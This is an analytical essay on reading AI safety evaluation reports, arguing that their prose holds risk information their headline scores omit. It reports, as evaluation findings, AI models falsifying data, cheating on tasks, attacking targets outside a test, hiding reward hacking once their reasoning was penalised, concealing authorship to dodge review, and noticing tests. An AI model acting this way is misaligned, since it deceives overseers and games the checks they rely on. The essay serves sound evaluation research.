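# What the text of AI safety evaluation reports says that their headline scores do not

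## What evaluation reports contain and what counts as extra information

In AI safety evaluation reports, AI developers and outside testers describe what an AI model can do, how it behaved in tests and how dangerous they think it is. Developers publish most of these reports when they release a model. The reports usually emphasize a handful of results, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or a verdict that it has not reached some dangerous level of skill. They also contain a lot of prose, including accounts of things that went wrong, caveats about the tests, expert opinions and occasionally disagreements. Readers who look only at the results may or may not miss information about the risk. Finance researchers have studied the same issue in stock analysts' reports and found that the text contains information that the analysts' forecasts do not.

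### Four kinds of document

The longest of these documents is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model under two sets of safeguards, was 319 pages long. This second card has chapters on weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's behaviour when nobody has asked it to misbehave, its possible welfare and its benchmark results. Customers, regulators, journalists and other researchers all use the same document, and few of them need all of it. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card chapter by chapter in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos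 5*, said he skipped parts. OpenAI supplements its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with a *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven numbered points in about a fortieth of the length.

A risk report is narrower. In it, a developer argues for an estimate of how large a given risk from its models is, for readers who want to check the argument and not just look up a result. Anthropic's internal rules require it to publish such reports regularly, and to add a discussion whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those the last report covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, gives more than sixty pages to misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It makes its case in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low,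 followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a supplement of the same kind for Mythos Preview.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. The attackers may be the developer's staff, hired experts or other AI models, and their writeup goes first to the engineers who have to fix the flaws. The public often gets only a few paragraphs and a chart in the system card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, on 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

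The fourth kind is written by outside evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's report. Examples are the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research groups METR and Apollo Research. They write for the developer, and often for officials and other researchers. Many readers learn of their findings through a summary in the developer's card, which can be wrong. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its summary of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's welfare to match the latest version of that group's report.

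### Headline score and narrative

A headline score is a summary number or a pass/fail verdict that a report gives as its main result. Examples include percentages, OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the "Critical" level of hacking capability, and Anthropic's judgement that the alignment risk from Mythos 5 is "very low". The narrative is the prose, including incidents, caveats, explanations, expert judgements and statements of doubt.

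OpenAI's summary of Apollo Research's work on Astra contains both a score and a narrative that qualifies it. Apollo gave the model a simulated job in research on the welfare of AI systems and counted how often it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the score alone, the newer model is about 200 times better. The next paragraph of the summary adds that in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was in a test, and that Apollo had only three days for the work. For these reasons, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

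The seven-point overview includes neither the rate nor Apollo's doubt. It includes the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In the full card, that point ends with a sentence about how evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) limits the results, but this sentence is missing from the standalone overview.

### When text adds information

To ask whether the narrative adds anything, one must first choose something to predict. Call this the outcome, Y: a later event or measurement against which people can check the report, such as a confirmed incident within a year or an independent retest. Let S be the headline score and T the text, or in practice some feature of it, such as whether it describes a specific failure. The text carries incremental information about the outcome if, for some score s and some text t that actually occur together,

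P(Y | S = s, T = t) ≠ P(Y | S = s).

The left side is the probability of the outcome given both the score and the text, and the right side is the probability given only the score. If the two are equal for every combination of score and text, the text is redundant for that outcome.

Suppose that 100 reports, each on a different model, all give a refusal rate of 99%. Twenty of them describe a specific way around the safeguards, and eight of those twenty models later have a confirmed incident, compared with four of the other eighty. From the refusal rate alone, a reader should estimate a 12% chance of an incident for every model. Reading the reports should change that estimate to 40% for the twenty and 5% for the rest.

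Warnings in a report add information to its score only if they help predict incidents among models with the same score. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 high-scoring models and 30% of 1,000 low-scoring models have incidents, regardless of what their reports contain. Authors put warnings in 100 reports from the first group and 900 from the second, because they want to explain poor scores. Incidents then follow 27.5% of the reports with warnings and 7.5% of those without, but this difference comes entirely from the scores.

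Much of a system card probably fails this test, which does no harm. Anthropic included a chapter of "Impressions" in the Mythos Preview card because formal evaluations often miss a model's character. One part describes what the model does when a user repeatedly sends "hi". Such quirks are merely interesting unless they correlate with later incidents. Other passages only repeat results already in the table. For example, below its results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, OpenAI writes that Astra scored 64.7 on the professional version, 4.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

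It is harder to decide whether text that helps a reader interpret a score counts as extra information. OpenAI set Astra hacking exercises that were close to impossible, and planted a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the test involved two planted services and unusually difficult exercises, and so gives limited evidence about other tasks. A newcomer learns a lot from this caution, but an expert who already knew the test's design learns nothing. The probabilities in the definition should therefore be those of a reader who already understands what the score measures. A caveat about the design doesn't change that reader's probabilities, but Apollo's finding that this particular model so often suspected it was being tested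 might, because the rate differs between models.

The rate of suspicion is also a number, so a researcher could count it among the scores, which would leave less for the text to add. Any claim about what the text adds depends on which scores are already counted, and a long card contains hundreds of them.

Reports can also omit interpretive text that readers need. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic rated 43% of its audit transcripts high for evaluation awareness. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to trust the alignment results less, or by how much.

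### Why the text might add nothing

The simplest reason to doubt that the text adds information is that authors may write it to justify a score they have already seen. Text written that way depends only on the score, so it can't give a reader more information than the score does. For example, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", which restates a chart. Stock caveats can't help readers tell a safer model from a more dangerous one either, because authors would print them whatever the result. OpenAI's warning that error rates do not represent average production traffic is true and useful, but the identical sentence appears in two separate sections of the Astra card.

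Reports are also hard to compare. A described failure is more informative if the reader knows whether other developers looked for it and what they found. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards (shorter descriptions that developers post with their models) from the sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels. When one card lacks a passage that another has, the reader often cannot tell whether the problem was absent, the developer never tested for it, or the passage is under another heading.

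Most readers also cannot verify what they read. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures diverged beyond a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Scores are the easiest part of a report for outsiders to check. Accounts of events on a company's internal systems are much harder to check, and Anthropic redacts passages from the risk reports it publishes. Developers have less reason to be precise when they expect no check, and readers who know this will have less reason to trust the reports.

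### Why it might add a great deal

Headline scores are too coarse to show some differences that the text describes. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, the same verdict earlier models received. Only the text shows that the company considered this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Verdicts on a worded scale also have few steps. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A smaller change in its view would have left the label the same.

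Some verdicts are judgements rather than measurements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each risk and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. Anthropic is fairly open about the role of judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had roughly reached the company's preset benchmark limits for automated AI research, and that the company was relying mainly on qualitative impressions to rule out the danger. When a verdict rests on judgement, the report's prose is the best place to look for the full opinion behind it.

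A score also applies only to the conditions tested. Astra made no attacks on the planted services, but elsewhere in the same card OpenAI summarises a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra had a hard exercise and what looked like accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, it went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project. With instructions that ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not yet tell how far this explained the attacks. Even so, the zero alone would give a reader a poor idea of how Astra behaves when the conditions change slightly.

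Finally, developers choose most of their tests in advance, so the scores cover failures that somebody had already thought of. Narrative can also describe failures that nobody anticipated. In the Mythos 5 card, for example, Anthropic describes a case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. A single episode doesn't show how often a failure happens, and developers pick which episodes to publish, but an episode can alert readers to a kind of failure that no score yet measures.

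### Tone and content

Tone is how favourable or unfavourable the wording is. Researchers usually measure it as the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, or do the same with words. It is easy to mistake for information. Compare two invented sentences:

- "We remain concerned about the model's behaviour in some workplace settings."
- "We remain concerned that the model took a service's access token and read staff messages with it."

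Both sentences are negative, so a sentence-by-sentence count gives them the same tone. But only the second describes an act that another tester could try to reproduce, a customer could guard against and a later incident could resemble. Sentences can also differ in tone while reporting the same fact, as "The safeguards stopped 98 of 100 attacks" and "Two of 100 attacks broke through" do.

Tone may still carry incremental information, as defined above. Authors who know of problems they have not described may write more cautiously than their scores require, and a reader could notice this. But authors may also write more favorably than their findings justify, and a reader who relies on tone will then be less accurate than one who ignores the prose.

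## How a headline score is computed and what it drops

To compute a headline score, testers choose tasks, give the model prompts and tools, run the tests, decide which runs count as successes, and average the results. They often then compare the average with a threshold. Each step discards information, and only some of it reappears in the report's text.

The research group METR publishes a score called the time horizon and describes its method in enough detail to follow every step. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier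 AI Models*. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, this method gave three very different horizons from one set of runs.

### Choosing the tasks

The task suite mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. This design makes results comparable between models, but leaves out work that depends on other people or has no agreed measure of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

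METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The older score could not reveal this weakness because no task in the older suite tested for it. Measurement remains difficult even with the added tasks. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

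The older suite, which the group used for GPT-5.6 Sol, also has few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours, and the group warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change a strong model's score a lot. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. According to the post, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in the score,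 often a factor of two in either direction.

### Prompts and tools

A language model needs extra software, called a scaffold, to use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six runs of each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A different scaffold or higher limits could produce a different score, but the published score usually reflects only the setup the testers chose.

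Prompts can affect how a model behaves as well as how much it achieves. METR believes the amount of cheating it observes depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions. This is plausible, since more explicit instructions nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Readers therefore need to know the instructions to interpret a rate of misbehaviour.

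### The counting rule

Testers next need a counting rule, which sorts runs into successes, failures and exclusions. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It solves the task honestly in 50, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. If the testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 50%. If they exclude the 20 cheating runs, the rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If they count cheating as success, it is 70%.

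METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in several ways. In some of its intermediate submissions it hid code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The group detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. Its estimates of the 50% time horizon were:

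| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, a model from months earlier, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out.

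The estimates differ far more than the success rates in the invented example because the suite has so few long tasks. A model's results on those tasks largely determine the task length at which its predicted success rate falls to 50%. If enough of them change from failures to successes, the predicted rate stays above 50% for every task in the suite, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation. An estimate of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task. Excluding the cheating runs didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the informative long tasks. This helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

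The confidence intervals do not include uncertainty about the counting rule. The group calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, which shows how much the estimate might vary with other tasks and attempts under the same rule. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would think a horizon of 71 hours very unlikely, yet the same runs give 71 hours under a different rule.

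It's not obvious which rule is best. Treating cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working code, and it keeps the score comparable with those of earlier models. But it may understate what a model can do, which matters to a reader worried about dangerous capabilities, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Treating cheating as success gives the model credit for finding holes in the test environment, a skill the task was not designed to test. Excluding cases of cheating is fair only if cheating is unrelated to how the model would otherwise have done, and a model might well cheat mostly on the tasks it can't solve.

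Under any of these rules, testers must also find the cheating. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss counts as an ordinary success.

### When the count falls and the behaviour grows

A count that depends on what a model discloses can be misleading. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly.

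The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Meanwhile, features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that most of the problem had gone away, when it had grown and become harder to see.

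If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase, while those the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, a drop of only 10%. On these rough assumptions, the 61% fall is a poor guide even to the number of hacks the model still disclosed.

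The run was small and was not part of any production model, so these figures do not apply to Argon as released. Google also compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The same effect could distort other scores. If testers looked for cheating by searching a model's reasoning for keywords, a model trained this way would appear to cheat less, and its time horizon would go up under the standard counting rule.

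### Averaging

Once the group has marked each run as a pass or a fail, it fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. In its March post, METR gives the predicted probability of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Rearranging the formula in the post gives the time horizon for 80% success as h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which roughly reproduces the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The curve predicts that the model will fail a two-hour task about a quarter of the time, which a reader who knows only the 12-hour figure might not expect.

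Averaging also removes the pattern of successes and failures across tasks, which matters to a user with one particular task. A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

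The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results are strictly better than the real ones. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve must slope gently to fit those failures, which moves the point where it reaches 50% to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

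The method also treats human completion times as exact, although they are quite noisy. By the group's own analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Researchers estimate the length of tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which the original method ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better supported than any single model's score.

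Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in time horizon need not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

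Some of the strongest warnings against reading too much into the score come from people who work on it. Writing for METR (2026), a main author of the original research said that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

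### Rare events and severe events

For safety, the most important losses from averaging often concern events that are rare or unusually harmful. Suppose that testers run a model 150 times and see no harmful act. The headline score is 0%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing 150 harmless runs in a row would be

0.98^150 ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 2%. In a million uses, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 harmful acts. A convenient approximation is that n runs without an event give an upper limit of 3/n, so testers who want to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 need about 30,000 clean runs.

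This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the true rate in use could be above the limit. Readers can't do the calculation if a report gives "0%" without the number of runs.

Severity is a separate problem, because a rate gives every event the same weight. Suppose that two models each cause harm in 10 of 1,000 runs, so both score 1%. Each of model A's ten harms costs $100 to repair. Nine of model B's do too, but in the tenth the model deletes a customer's records and causes $1 million of damage. The average damage per run is

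- model A: (10 × $100) / 1,000 = $1
- model B: (9 × $100 + $1,000,000) / 1,000 ≈ $1,001.

Model B has the same rate of harm but has done about a thousand times as much damage. Weighting the score by severity would help, but the result would be very imprecise because it would depend almost entirely on one event. After one severe event in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate of such events runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. A reader would probably learn more from a description of how the deletion happened, including whether the model ignored a warning, than from a more precise score.

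### Comparing with a threshold

The last step replaces an estimate and its uncertainty with a verdict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this threshold and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Because METR considered the model's time horizon estimate unreliable, it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

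The argument is reasonable and its conclusion may well be right, but the verdict "threshold not reached" would read the same if the main measurement had worked and the model had fallen clearly short. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know that the measurement had failed, that some of the evidence came from the developer, or that the developer had to approve the evaluator's text.

A later verdict also rested on narrow evidence. In November 2026, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. The group included this explanation directly below its conclusion, where readers can hardly miss it. In other reports they may have to look further:

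| Step | What the score drops | Where it usually appears, if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Kinds of work that nobody tested; how much a few tasks affect the result | Methods section, limitations, appendix |
| Prompts and tools | Results under other instructions, scaffolds and budgets | Methods section, or an outside evaluator's own report |
| Counting rule | Cheating, exclusions, and the score under other rules | Footnotes, notes on scoring, sometimes the evaluator's summary |
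| Detection of misbehaviour | Acts that the model did not disclose and reviewers missed | Discussion of monitoring; accounts of incidents |
| Averaging | The pattern across tasks, rare events, and how severe each event was | Charts by task, raw data, descriptions of single episodes |
| Comparison with a threshold | The margin, the uncertainty, and the evidence behind the verdict | The reasons given beside the verdict, or a separate risk report |

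## How to read a report for what its scores omit

The passages that qualify a headline score can be a long way from it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic first published in February 2026, a one-line survey result is on page 13 and the answers behind it are on page 185. A fixed order of work makes such passages easier to find:

1. List the headline claims.
2. Find the evidence that each claim rests on.
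3. Label the passages about that evidence by type, such as an incident or a disagreement.
4. Check the counts in the summaries against the detailed text.
5. Compare the report with the developer's previous one.
6. Record which results an outsider could verify.

The Opus 4.6 card is good to practise on because METR, an outside evaluator, later assessed much of the same evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

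### From a claim to its evidence

One of the safety claims Anthropic makes at the front of the card is that the model does not cross AI R&D-4, the next threshold in the company's rules on automated AI research. It helps to copy out the definition along with the verdict. A model crosses this threshold if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. A very capable model could still fall below it, for example if it could do most of that researcher's short tasks but couldn't manage a long project.

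Most of the results in the chapter on automated tests count against ruling out the capability threshold. Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup on a task to speed up the training of a small language model, where the task's threshold was fourfold. Its best result on a task to optimise low-level code was a 427-fold speedup, and Anthropic equates 300-fold with 40 hours of expert work. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have made Anthropic confident in ruling out the capability threshold.

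Anthropic concludes that most of these tests are saturated, meaning the model scores too high for them to rule anything out. It says its verdict rests primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. A reader could easily miss that Anthropic now relies mainly on the survey rather than the tests, because in one sentence of the same chapter it still calls a suite of the automated tests "load-bearing".

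### Labelling the passages

Once the reader knows which evidence matters, the next job is to go through the text about it and label each relevant passage. Six types cover most of what scores leave out:

| Type of passage | Question to ask | Example from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | What did the model do, and in what setting? | The model repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of the code-optimisation test |
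| Limit of method | What could this test have missed? | Anthropic used the model to debug its own tests under time pressure |
| Judgement in place of measurement | Whose judgement, and what would have changed it? | Anthropic relied on a staff survey and set no cut-off in advance |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and what happened to their view? | Five of 16 staff first gave answers that conflicted with the verdict |
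| Untested condition | Would the result hold in a setting nobody tried? | Anthropic gives a result with an experimental scaffold for only one of its research tests |
| Redaction | Has anyone who read the missing text said whether it matters? | Anthropic withheld five passages of a related risk report from the public |

Some passages need two labels. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, but only 190-fold with the standard one. The passage describes a limit of the standard test and also raises the question of how the experimental scaffold would affect results on the other tasks. This matters for the verdict because the survey asked what the model could do with better tools.

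Outside testing needs labels too. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of the model, which is a limit of method. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment, so anything it would have tested with more time is an untested condition.

Redactions are the hardest passages to weigh because readers cannot see what is missing, so it helps when someone who has seen the missing text says whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside four companies. At the top, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

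### Checking the counts

In the release chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic writes that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model could fully automate entry-level research jobs at the company with current or near-future tools. The next paragraph says that some respondents felt the model would already be able to do so with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic explains in the detailed section how it came to include both statements.

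The survey asked whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability above 50%. The first answers were:

- 11 people thought this unlikely
- 3 thought it likely
- 2 thought such a replacement was already possible.

Five of the 16 initially disagreed with the verdict. Several of them had given other answers that fit poorly with their disagreement, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The summary's "0 of 16" is the count after these conversations.

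The follow-up was reasonable, because the conflicting answers needed an explanation. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 people who answered "unlikely", some of whom may also have misread the question. If a company rechecks only the answers that conflict with its conclusion, corrections can only move the count toward that conclusion.

Even a score of "0 of 16" would be weak evidence, because the question used 50% as its cutoff. If every participant had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". Mowshowitz argues that even a 10% chance should trigger the stricter safeguards, since the task was to rule the threshold out, not just to find it improbable. He also asks how many "yes" answers would have changed the decision. Anthropic had not set a number, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many.

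Not every mismatch favours the developer. In its summary of one suite of tests, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 crossed every threshold except the one for a forecasting task. But the report later gives the model's pass rate on the complex tests for a new compiler as 65.8%, below the 90% threshold, so the summary makes the model look more capable than it was. Other mismatches have innocent explanations. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is 68.8% in the main table and 69.17% in the text, apparently because the two figures come from different effort settings. It is worth checking for an explanation like this before calling a discrepancy an error.

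### Comparing with the previous report

Comparing a card with the previous one shows what the developer changed. Anthropic put the staff survey last in the autonomy section of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, after the automated tests, and first in the Opus 4.6 card. The order of headings alone proves little, but here it matches a real change in the evidence Anthropic based its verdict on.

Sentences repeated from earlier reports deserve less weight than new ones. Anthropic copied a warning from the Opus 4.5 card into the Opus 4.6 card that confidently ruling out the thresholds was becoming harder. But the statement that the case for Opus 4.6 was "more tenuous than for any previous model" can't have come from an earlier card. Finance researchers have found that changed wording in company filings helps predict later results, which is another reason to read the changes first.

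The reader should also check whether the test changed. The earlier surveys had concentrated on staff who used the models most. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. A footnote explains that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. The median participant estimated that Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive, a smaller gain than in previous surveys. That drop is poor evidence about the model because the surveys sampled different people.

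Thresholds can also change. In a trial where experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, Anthropic previously treated an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it consulted experts and lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. Participants averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the verdict. But a later model that averaged three failures would no longer trigger the warning. Participants also had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5, so the rise from 5.6 failures to 6.6 may partly reflect the shorter time.

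By June 2026 the definition behind the research verdict had changed. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It answered no, because the model had shown shortcomings in internal use and AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A reader who compared only the verdicts, "not reached" in February and "not applicable" in June, might think Anthropic had asked the same question both times.

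Developers revise their reports, so readers should note which version they are using. For 16 days, the summary of the Mythos 5 card described alignment risk as "low", while the relevant section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary in June. In August, it reassessed the risk and raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Without the list of changes, a reader could mistake the June correction for a reassessment.

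Most revisions are smaller. In March, Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's web-search scores from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more cases of the model reaching answers by unintended means. Anthropic also removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because the quotation had come from Opus 4.6. That correction may matter more than the score change to anyone studying the text.

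### What an outside reviewer found

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the same survey to argue for the broader conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR judged the evidence inadequate to establish this in its review of the report, published that May.

METR had access to the full survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found a problem that public readers could not have seen. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a negative. According to METR, an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR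 included this problem in its original review but not among the issues in its updated version, where it assumed that Anthropic would correct the wording.

The missing answer changes the count by at most one, but METR had larger concerns about how much the survey could show. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the responses could not distinguish a negligible chance from a substantial one. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that staff could judge such effects accurately.

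METR rated some other problems as minor. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether to apply a stricter safety level, a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have encouraged low answers, and the sample was small. Mowshowitz had suspected that the follow-up amounted to reminding people not to say yes. METR shared the general worry but saw no reason to expect strong pressure in this case. It saw only summaries, so the question isn't fully settled.

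The argument also had a gap, because AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation, but METR thought it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the same dangers.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

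### Why a weakly supported conclusion can be true

METR's position is consistent because it graded the quality of the argument separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion. Whether a model can replace a researcher depends on the model, so a poor survey leaves the answer uncertain but doesn't make "yes" more likely.

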